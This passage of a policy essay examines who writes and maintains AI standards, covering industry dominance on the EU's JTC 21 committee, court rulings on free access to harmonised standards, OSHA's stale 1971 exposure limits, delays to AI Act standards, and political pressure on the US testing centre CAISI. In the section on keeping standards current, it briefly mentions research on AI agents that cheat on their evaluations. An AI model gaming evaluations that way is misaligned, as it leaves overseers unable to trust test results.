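The Commission told the campaigners that more than 200 experts were registered, so they had missed over a quarter of the committee. Their method could also easily overstate the business share, because consultants use LinkedIn to find clients, while a civil servant may never mention the committee there. The campaigners, however, saw no reason to expect bias in what people disclose online.

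The European Commission has given two accounts of the committee's membership. In January 2025 its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. It relied on a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group had sent to members in March 2025.

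Outsiders can't check that figure because the results are on an internal platform. In September 2025 the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which runs the inclusiveness group's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), promised a synthesis in the next issue, but that issue did not contain one. In December ETUC listed the questionnaire's subjects, such as gender balance and experience, but gave no numbers.

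The two counts may not conflict much. In the LinkedIn sample, 65 people worked for neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the non-business side would have had a majority, with 72 of the 143 places. So the answer depends largely on how to classify consultants, who don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

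CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. That is plausible, since *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, puts the committee at more than 300 experts. But the number of participants is little guide to who has influence.

### Votes and stamina

National standards bodies vote in JTC 21, and each forms its position in a national "mirror committee". Companies held 56 per cent of the places on these committees in France, 50 per cent in Britain and 58 per cent in the Netherlands, as Kroet reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). Civil society held 4 per cent of the places in France and two of the 89 in Britain.

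A multinational can join the committee of every country where it has a branch. An anonymous expert described to Corporate Europe Observatory how people from seven countries supported the same point in a meeting: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also described seeing experts from one company defend each other's comments on behalf of different countries.

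Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national committee has agreed on, even if Microsoft would prefer another, but they help to shape that position. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five do any writing.

Taking part in the drafting requires time and money. The draft on risk management drew more than 1,300 comments, and the one on quality management more than 1,100. Members may have to answer each comment, and in late 2025 the risk group was still working through over 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, as well as a membership fee to their national body. One non-profit participant waited nine months for access to the documents.

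The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. According to the Commission, they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year between them, which has to cover every standard they work on, from toys to machinery. The share of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents workers, is €366,000. ETUC reported that the consumer organisation ANEC paid for a nine-member AI task force with a grant from a charity, the European AI & Society Fund.

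None of the four can vote on JTC 21's decisions, but they have some positions of influence. The small-business organisation, SBS, leads the working group for the standards on risk and quality management, and ETUC has led the inclusiveness group since it began in 2023. The environmental organisation, ECOS, mostly monitors the work.

Access is patchy at national level too. Of 14 member states that answered the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight had no contact point for small firms, civil society or academics who wanted to take part in any standards work.

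Deadlines increase the advantage of organisations that can take part continuously. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked for small drafting groups of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments. ETUC reported that some committee members objected and that the chair drew up a plan to meet their concerns. The Commission supported the measures and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. A charity with one part-time specialist will find it harder to get into such a group than a company with four.

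Companies' strength in numbers hasn't always decided the result, however. Experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed the EU to use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management requirements. In that standard, risk means risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profits. After a dispute that delayed the work by over a year, the committee wrote a separate European text, EN 18286, and its working group approved the draft unanimously. The companies lost because the Act was about risks to people and the Commission was prepared to reject a standard that wasn't. They would face less resistance on questions where the law is vaguer.

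### NIST's consortium

NIST published the membership of its AI safety consortium when it launched the group in February 2024. The more than 200 members included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, along with universities, state and local bodies and civil-society groups. Applicants had to say what expertise, data or equipment they would contribute, which is easier for a developer than for a small charity.

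A member of the consortium has less formal power than a national body on JTC 21, because NIST's staff decide what NIST publishes. But without records of the meetings, outsiders can't see which members influenced the staff. Anyone in a CEN-CENELEC country can read and comment on a draft European standard during the public enquiry, even without joining a standards body, but they can't find out who wrote it.

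### Should a committee decide questions of rights?

Standards bodies have long dealt with matters such as how much of a chemical a toy may contain. The researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell have pointed out that the AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Its Article 9, for example, requires the risk left after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much risk that is.

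Writing AI standards involves political as well as technical questions, as the example of a recruitment tool shows. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A perfectly accurate tool would pick those 50 men and 30 women. A tool required to pick 40 of each would have to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. Someone who thinks past discrimination explains the gap in qualifications may prefer equal numbers, but someone who thinks only present ability matters will not, and more engineering knowledge won't settle their disagreement.

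In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the draft law's requirements were so general that the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies, where the European Parliament has no veto and organisations representing the public have little experience. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later concluded that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer the hard legal and political questions the Act raises. Most experts it consulted thought the barriers to meaningful civil society participation were prohibitive.

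A standards committee can avoid hard questions by specifying a procedure. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, said that a standard might list steps for detecting bias in data, and that a company could follow them all and still cause the harm they were meant to prevent.

In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt favour standards that require developers to run certain tests and to document and disclose the results, but leave the choice of an acceptable result to people closer to the system's use. This would spare the standards committee that political decision. But the choice would often pass to a buyer, such as an employer purchasing recruitment software, that has its own interest in the answer and no more of a democratic mandate than the committee.

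The Commission replies that the mandate comes from public authorities before, during and after the drafting. It requests the standard, makes CEN and CENELEC report every six months on whom they have involved, and assesses the finished text. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including technical requirements that weren't specific enough. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

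This review is a good answer to the charge that nobody supervises the committee. It is weaker on values, because the officials compare the text with the law, and a legal term like "acceptable" fits many different thresholds. The committee chooses among them. The Commission also says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the university's legal scholar Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw want the Commission to take back contested subjects by presiding over "common specifications" for digital products that cause significant political disagreement. That would make the Commission politically responsible for the threshold, but it would still need technical advice, much of it presumably from the same companies.

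Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to publish its members' affiliations and its minutes, and consultants to name their clients. The Commission replied that its own expert groups have such rules, but that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies and the expertise the committee needs. A ban would do so, but publishing affiliations wouldn't exclude anyone. The Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert, so apart from the unpublished questionnaire it has no official figures on who employs the people who write the standards it gives legal effect to.

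### The European rulings

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as purely private documents. The first arose after James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. A mineral in the rock swelled and cracked the floors and ceilings, and the builder sued the supplier. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard that covered this kind of material.

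That raised a preliminary problem, because the Court of Justice can interpret EU law but not private documents. In October 2016 it ruled that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law. A private body had written it, but to implement a directive, at the Commission's request and under the Commission's supervision. The standard also had legal effects only because the Commission had published a reference to it in the Official Journal.

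Under the same judgment, the presumption of conformity helped a product onto the market but did not determine whether an Irish court would find the rock good enough under a contract of sale. By the same reasoning, a company that follows EN 18286 could still lose a contract dispute over its AI system.

The second case was about whether people must pay to read this law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which earn money by selling their texts. A lower EU court upheld the refusal.

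The Court of Justice overturned both decisions in March 2024. It reasoned as follows:

1. Harmonised standards are part of EU law, as it had held in *James Elliott*.
2. The rule of law requires that people have free access to EU law, so that they can find out their rights and obligations.
3. Someone may need the text of a standard to check whether a product meets the legal requirements.
4. There is therefore an overriding public interest in disclosure, which outweighs the commercial interests.

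The Court didn't decide whether standards can be protected by copyright. ETUC (2025) reported that some national standards bodies have since given limited access to the texts affected, and that ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have sued to stop the Commission releasing their international standards. The outcome matters for AI because many European AI standards are copies of international ones.

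The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It says that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes. On this reading, people can request free access to an AI standard once it has been cited, but not to records of the discussions that produced it.

The European Ombudsman thinks the question of minutes and lists of participants is still open. In a letter published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court took no position on them, and asked for a meeting about whether the Commission could require more openness. Her page on the case, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, still showed no outcome in October 2026.

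The Commission stresses how closely it supervises the committee when accused of giving away public power, but stresses that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations when asked for the committee's papers. The first defence makes the second look weaker, because the *James Elliott* judgment relied on supervision to make standards part of EU law.

### Standards in American law

American agencies often write private standards into law by referring to them, a practice called incorporation by reference. Federal rules require the text to be "reasonably available", but not necessarily free. They also limit the reference to the edition the agency approved, so a private committee can't amend federal law by revising its standard.

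American courts have approached free access through copyright. In 2002 a federal appeals court held in *Veeck* that a man could post the building codes of two Texas towns online, even though a private organisation had written them, because they had become the law. In 2023 another appeals court ruled that Public.Resource.Org, the organisation in the European case, could post standards incorporated into federal law. The court called this fair use, an exception to copyright for certain purposes, and the publishers kept their copyright. American readers therefore rely on someone being willing to post the text, whereas Europeans can ask the Commission for it.

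NIST's own documents don't have this problem, because works of the federal government have no copyright in the United States and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is free online. But a law that named ISO/IEC 42001 would refer readers to a text that ISO sells.

### What the public wants

People are generally more likely to support AI rules than to trust the governments that would write them. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024. Of these, 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent that it would go too far. But 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

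In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technology competition, surveyed over 3,000 American adults. Eighty per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development even with fewer rules. Asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72 per cent chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies themselves.

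Few people would object to "independent experts" in a survey, though, and the question doesn't specify who pays them. The engineers on JTC 21 are experts, but many work for companies that will have to follow the standards, and respondents who learned that might not count them as independent.

Republicans and Democrats differ less over keeping the rules than over trusting the government to regulate AI. In the Gallup survey, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to keep the rules, a gap of nine points. In Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which surveyed 3,605 Americans in March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, a gap of 18 points. A Republican president had taken office two months earlier. Americans often trust the federal government more when their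 own party holds the White House, so the gap may well reverse when the presidency next changes party, although a single survey can't show that.

The same Pew study covered 24 other countries, with about 28,000 more respondents. Trust in one's own country to regulate AI ranged from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece, and Americans were almost evenly split, with 44 per cent trusting and 47 per cent not. Across all 25 countries, the median shares with at least some trust in each regulator were:

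| Regulator | Median share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% |
| The European Union | 53% |
| The United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

These figures suggest that a standard known as American or Chinese would start at a disadvantage abroad, at least with the public. But the Pew question was about regulating in general, and many respondents probably based their answers on their overall opinion of the country. The people who adopt technical standards are mostly engineers and company lawyers, who choose for other reasons.

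British respondents seem to want someone to have power over AI companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024 and found that 72 per cent would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. Eighty-eight per cent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk, a power that standards committees do not have.

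Many people also support international rules. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters expected international law to be part of it. Respondents could support several kinds of regulation at once, so this doesn't show that they would accept an international rule in place of their own government's.

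None of these surveys had people choose between authors for the same rule. Someone may prefer independent experts in principle but still accept a government standard over having none, or prefer a strict rule from a government they dislike to a weak one from a committee they admire. An experiment could test this by asking people to choose between two proposals that differ in author, strictness and cost. Asking them again after an election would show how much their trust depends on the institution and how much on the party running it.

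## How standards are revised or left to age

Most arguments about who should write a standard concern its first edition. Far fewer people take part in the second, although the science and the products may both have changed by then. A standard can stay in force for decades after its users have stopped believing in it.

### The maintenance cycle

Maintaining a standard usually takes seven steps:

| Step | What happens | Who usually pays |
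|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Someone checks whether the text still fits the science and the market | The standard's owner, if it has set money aside |
| Proposal | The owner decides to keep, revise or withdraw the standard | Taxpayers for a regulator; members' fees and sales of standards for a private body |
| Drafting | Staff or committee members write the new text | Taxpayers for a regulator; the members' employers for a committee |
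| Comment | Outsiders object and the drafters reply | Each commenter, and whoever pays the drafters |
| Approval | National bodies vote, or an official signs | The voting bodies or the regulator, plus both sides' legal costs if someone sues |
| Transition | Users change their products and paperwork | The companies that follow the standard |
| Withdrawal | The owner cancels the old edition | The owner, and any legislature whose laws cite that edition |

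Checking whether a standard is still adequate is easy to neglect because nobody is waiting for the result, so many standards bodies, including ISO, review each standard at a fixed interval, commonly five years. Moving to a new edition meets resistance because the companies that complied first have the most to lose from it. For the same reason, organisations that had installed the DES cipher tended to ask NIST to keep it.

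### Workplace exposure limits from 1971

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits how much of a chemical workplace air may contain. It adopted most of these limits in 1971, under a law that gave it two years to adopt existing federal and consensus standards through a shortened process. That process required no public hearing or comment, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992).

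OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) reports that about 400 of the agency's exposure limits came from a 1968 list by ACGIH, a private association of industrial hygienists. Congress meant them as initial protection and called it "essential" that OSHA constantly improve them. But according to Claims Journal (2014), 95 per cent had not changed since 1971. Most guard against the immediate effects of a chemical and take no account of newer research on illness from long exposure to smaller amounts.

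OSHA tried to update its chemical exposure limits in 1989 with a single rule that tightened 212 limits and added 164 new ones. The agency discussed over 2,000 studies, surveyed 5,700 companies and estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year. Some companies sued because OSHA had dealt with so many chemicals at once, and unions sued because they thought several limits were too weak. They challenged only 23 of the rule's 428 limits, but a federal appeals court struck down all of them in July 1992.

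The court relied on a 1980 Supreme Court decision about benzene, which held that OSHA must show a significant risk at the existing limit before it can lower that limit. OSHA usually treats one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career as clearly significant. In 1989 it looked for studies that found harm below the old limit, and then often applied a safety margin, without calculating the risk for each chemical. The court said OSHA had not justified those margins. OSHA also judged whether companies could afford the new limits by broad economic sector, and the court objected that a sector's average can hide a small industry that the rule would ruin. The objection is fair, but answering it for hundreds of chemicals in every industry that uses them takes far more staff than OSHA has.

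In 1995 OSHA tried again, on a smaller scale, to update its exposure limits. It picked 60 chemicals, narrowed the list to 20 and then to seven, studied those for several years and issued no rule. It dropped some because companies had already reduced exposure on their own, and others because the analysis would have cost too much. Almost everyone OSHA consulted agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported its approach.

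*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA finished 58 major standards between 1981 and 2010, taking an average of seven years and nine months for each. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years. At the average pace, OSHA would need about 310 years to replace 400 limits if it ran ten projects at a time, each covering one limit.

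GAO's interviewees attributed OSHA's delays in issuing standards to extra procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the strict test that courts apply to the agency's evidence. Nine of the 58 standards had deadlines set by Congress or a court, and those nine took about four years and seven months. Congress had also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps, so the deadlines may not fully explain the shorter time.

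### Law and professional opinion

On its website, OSHA calls many of its 1971 limits "outdated and inadequate" and lists newer limits from other bodies beside them. It warns that exposure above some of the newer limits may be hazardous even when the employer is obeying the law. For toluene, a common solvent, the legal limit is 200 parts per million, as EHS Today reported. The federal research institute for workplace health recommends 100, and ACGIH recommends 20.

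Many large companies have written their own limits, according to OSHA. A survey of its subscribers by the trade magazine ISHN found that 85 per cent used OSHA's limits, 35 per cent used ACGIH's and 24 per cent used their company's own, which were almost always stricter. Respondents could give more than one answer, and people who subscribe to a safety magazine probably take more care than most. The old limits are still in use because inspectors can enforce them, but they have lost much of their acceptance because they stayed in law unchanged, and many specialists look elsewhere to decide what is safe.

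ACGIH can update its list regularly partly because it considers only health. It ignores whether a limit is affordable or technically possible, which are the questions on which OSHA failed. It also says that nobody should turn its figures into law without considering those questions, and it can't protect a worker whose employer ignores its limits.

Legal force alone does not explain why OSHA's limits stopped being updated. Clean Air Act standards are also binding, but the Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review them regularly, and EPA officials told GAO that this helped keep the work moving. The law behind OSHA's limits does not require regular review. California, which runs its own workplace inspections, enforces a longer list of limits.

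OSHA is still revising its rules on particular chemicals. *14 OSHA Rulemaking Records Reopen After Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2026), from AIHA, the professional association for industrial hygienists, describes 14 proposals affecting standards on substances such as benzene and lead, but the proposals concern respirators.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST has found it much easier to maintain its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risk of computer attacks. It published the framework in 2014, made modest changes in 2018 and issued version 2.0 in February 2024. The last revision took about two years, with a request for comments in early 2022 and a full draft in 2023.

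The original NIST Cybersecurity Framework had five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Version 2.0 added a sixth, "govern", which covers who in an organisation is responsible for what. It also widened the intended audience from operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure to organisations of every kind. NIST put practical examples and cross-references to other standards online, where it can change them without issuing a new edition.

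Governments have adopted the framework. A 2017 executive order told federal agencies to use it, and a 2018 Ohio law lists it among those that can give a company a defence if customers sue after a data breach. Private companies' use of it is harder to establish. In 2020 GAO found that most of the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had no way to measure how many organisations in their sectors had adopted it. NIST still builds on the framework and is developing a profile of it for AI, which covers securing AI systems, defending against attackers who use AI, and using AI for defence (NIST, 2026).

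NIST did not have to prove to a court that each change was necessary and affordable, because the framework doesn't bind private companies. It also names results, such as detecting an intrusion, which go out of date more slowly than a figure for the safe concentration of toluene. A guide that set a password length would have needed revising sooner. So good maintenance only partly explains the framework's survival.

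### Late standards for the EU's AI Act

The EU's standards for high-risk AI fell behind schedule before they were finished. The European Commission first requested them on 22 May 2023, but lawmakers did not adopt the final AI Act until June 2024, so the CEN-CENELEC committee spent its first year drafting against a law that could still change. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, they adopted measures to speed up the work and set a new target of the last quarter of 2026. A month later, at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission was still pressing for the standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue".

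The dates for EN 18286, the quality management standard, show where the time went. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, a catalogue entry for the draft, shows that the public enquiry began on 30 October 2025. A later entry from CEN records the close of a formal vote on 11 June 2026, so this standard seems not to have used the shortcut of skipping the vote. It gained legal effect on 14 October. The time divides up as follows:

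| Stage | Length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| First request to public enquiry | 892 days | 72% |
| Public enquiry to close of vote | 224 days | 18% |
| Close of vote to legal effect | 125 days | 10% |

If EN 18286 is typical, cutting the public stages saves little time, because the committee spent most of the development time agreeing on a draft. According to the law firm CMS, committee members who objected to the faster procedure also warned that it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

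CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as part of a broader suite of standards, but in early December 2026 the law firm Arthur Cox was still reporting it as the first with legal effect. Most of the ten areas in the Commission's request therefore have no cited standard as the year ends.

Lawmakers responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties for systems such as recruitment software were due to apply, and postponed them by 16 months, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reported. Lawmakers cited both the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500. The Act will now take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), five years after the first request for standards.

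Some effects of the delay will continue after it ends. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A company could therefore launch recruitment software in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it left the design largely alone, which gives it a reason to avoid improving the product.

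In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which no standard can fix. The extra time does help with a narrower problem, the lack of an agreed way for companies to show compliance, provided that the committee uses it.

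Outsiders still struggle to follow the committee's work. The European Ombudsman first asked the Commission whether it could require more openness, then on 27 November 2026 formally called for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The call came after the first standard was finished but early enough to affect most of the others.

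### Who must review the text

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, both make companies update their own documents more often than the code or the law itself changes.

The Code requires companies with the most advanced models to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is inadequate. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. It also requires them to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. It doesn't name an edition of those standards, so the requirement also covers later editions.

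The arrangements for revising the public text differ more. Article 56 of the AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate review of codes of practice "as appropriate", particularly as new standards emerge, but sets no date. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can act on the advice. California is therefore less likely to overlook the need for revision, while the EU can change its text more easily once somebody raises the issue.

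The European Commission can also change what the Code means in practice by explaining it, as the AI Office did at its July meeting with signatories. In October 2026 DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, on the commitment to decide who in a company answers for serious risks. The report examines the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and adds a detailed checklist. It separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and giving assurance that the system works. Guidance like this takes much less time than amending the Code. But signatories, who agreed to the commitment, had no vote on the checklist, and the AI Office may well come to expect them to follow it.

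### How far AI moves during drafting

One common measure of AI progress is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the best models complete half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says this length doubles roughly every four months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives a slower doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

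If drafting a standard takes *T* and task length doubles every *d*, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) before the standard comes out. With three years of drafting, that factor is 512 if task length doubles every four months and about 48 if it doubles every 196 days.

| Time spent drafting | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.9-fold |
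| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 48-fold |

If a committee starts work when the best models can handle one-hour tasks, then three years later the best models will handle tasks of 512 hours, about 13 working weeks, at the faster rate, or 48 hours at the slower one. Even if the committee allowed for progress by testing models on tasks that last a full working day, its test would be too easy at either rate.

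These figures are extrapolations. METR also measured a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would mean about 5,000-fold growth in three years. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Nobody has confirmed that any model can do 512-hour tasks, and the trend could slow.

The length of the tasks a model can handle matters much more to some parts of a standard than to others. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network may be useless after a year. A rule that a named executive must approve each release is as workable for a model that handles 500-hour tasks as for one that handles one-hour tasks, though the executive's decision will be harder.

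### Four ways to keep a standard current

A fixed threshold is easy to check and lets companies plan. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which a developer can estimate before it starts training. But as methods improve, a model below the threshold can be as capable as earlier models above it, and as computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers models that are no longer at the frontier. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) avoids this problem by defining frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed computing threshold, because the frontier moves. That definition suits a research report better than a law, because a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied.

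A standard can instead specify how to test a model and leave the pass mark to someone else, as Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose. NIST's draft guidelines on automated evaluations take this approach and describe how to make results valid, transparent and repeatable. CAISI found that fixed security tests often overestimate how well a model resists attackers who adapt. It built a system that keeps searching for better attacks and measures how much effort a successful one takes. A test like this ages slowly because it improves along with the attackers. However, a model that scored well in 2026 and one that scored badly in 2027 may be equally secure, because the later model faced better attacks. Few companies could run such a system. CAISI has also published research on AI agents that cheat on their evaluations.

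Process duties, such as those in EN 18286 and the Code's rules on responsibility, last longest because they apply more to the company's organisation than to the model. But a company can follow every step and still cause harm, as Kris Shrishak said of bias checks.

Finally, a standards body can keep the main text stable and put the parts that age fastest, such as lists of known attacks and test questions, in a short technical annex with its own timetable. If the annex were updated every six months, task length would grow two- or threefold between editions, which a well-designed test could allow for. NIST's online examples for the Cybersecurity Framework already work roughly like this, though they are voluntary.

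An annex with legal force would be harder to update quickly. EN 18286 took legal effect about four months after its vote closed. If the Commission took that long with each edition of an annex revised every six months, an edition would have legal effect for only two months before the next one came out. In the United States, a court could ask for the same detailed justification it demanded from OSHA, which would make the annex as slow to update as any other rule.

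Frequent revision also leaves less time for consultation. Small organisations that already struggle to keep up with JTC 21 probably couldn't comment on a new annex twice a year, even when it settled a political question such as which applicants a recruitment tool may reject. A standards body could reduce the problem by consulting widely on the rules for changing the annex, including who may change it, on what evidence, and how much a figure may change without a full public process. It could then publish its reasons for each change and take comments afterwards. Critics would still be at a disadvantage because companies would already have paid to comply by the time they objected.

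An expiry date would force a decision, because each edition would lapse unless someone renewed it. But a late renewal would leave users without a standard in force. If OSHA's 1971 chemical exposure limits had carried an expiry date, American workers could have had no legal limits for most of the chemicals on the list after a court struck down the 1989 update.

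## What a change of government does to a standard

A new government can end a standard in a day, far faster than the years it takes an unrevised standard to go out of date. How easily it can do so depends mainly on the kind of document that gave the standard its force.

### How hard each instrument is to undo

An American president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing another, without giving reasons. Agency guidance is about as easy to remove, since an official can withdraw a document or delete a web page. Courts seldom hear challenges to a withdrawal, because anyone who was free to ignore the guidance has usually lost nothing that a court can restore.

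A formal rule is harder to undo because an agency normally has to repeal it the same way it made it, by publishing a proposal, taking comments and explaining its decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court considered how good that explanation must be.

In 1977 the Carter administration ordered carmakers to fit either air bags or automatic seat belts, both of which protect people who take no action themselves. The Reagan administration cancelled the requirement in 1981, before it took effect. Its regulators had found that carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 per cent of cars. People could unhook most of these belts and leave them unhooked, so the rule might save few lives. State Farm, an insurer that paid for crash injuries, sued.

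All nine justices ruled against the government. They reasoned that if the agency expected people to unhook the seat belts, it should at least have considered requiring air bags. The Court held that an agency must justify repealing a rule more fully than not making one in the first place. The transport department issued a new requirement in 1984, and Congress made air bags compulsory in a 1991 law.

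Justice William Rehnquist agreed about the air bags but added that an agency may reasonably reassess a rule's costs and benefits after voters change the administration. In 2009, in a case about swearing on television, the Court held that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one. The agency must give a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings or if people have relied on the old one. A new government can therefore repeal a safety rule because its priorities differ, but the repeal takes time, happens in public and can fail in court.

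Rules that an administration finishes late in its term have less protection. Under a 1996 law, Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majorities if the president agrees. In March 2001 it cancelled a rule on repetitive-strain injuries, four months after the workplace safety agency OSHA issued it and about ten years after work on it began. The 1996 law also forbids an agency to issue substantially the same rule again without new legislation, so an administration that rushed out an AI rule in its last months could make it harder for its successors to issue one.

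Statutes are the hardest to undo, because both houses of Congress must pass a repeal, and then either the president must sign it or two-thirds of each house must vote to override a veto. Congress can still weaken a statute without repealing it, as it did when it cut the fines for violating fuel-economy standards to zero.

### The American AI centre from 2023 to 2026

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has had almost none of this protection. A government can affect such a body through its legal basis, funding, staff, name, scope and freedom to publish.

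| Date | Event | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI, and the Commerce Department sets up the AI Safety Institute | Legal basis |
| Jan 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | Legal basis |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the institute CAISI | Name and scope |
| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan tells NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework | Name and scope |
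| Apr 2026 | The White House removes a new director | Staff |
| May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with three more developers, and the notice then disappears | Publication |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order on voluntary testing, and officials tell CAISI to stop publishing evaluations | Legal basis, publication |
| July 2026 | The next director resigns | Staff |
| Aug 2026 | The White House finishes a voluntary testing framework and does not release it | Publication |
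| Sept 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Legal basis |
| Nov 2026 | Reports emerge that staff of the centre, now called CAISSI, have to report informally to the White House | Staff, name and scope |
| Dec 2026 | Officials and the six companies set dates for the Accord's first steps | Legal basis |

Of these events, only the revocation in January 2025 coincided with a change of government. The 2026 changes had other causes. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report from June, points to the administration's feud with Anthropic and its alarm at models that can carry out cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos. A standard-setter can therefore lose its position without a change of government, if the administration changes its mind.

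### Legal basis

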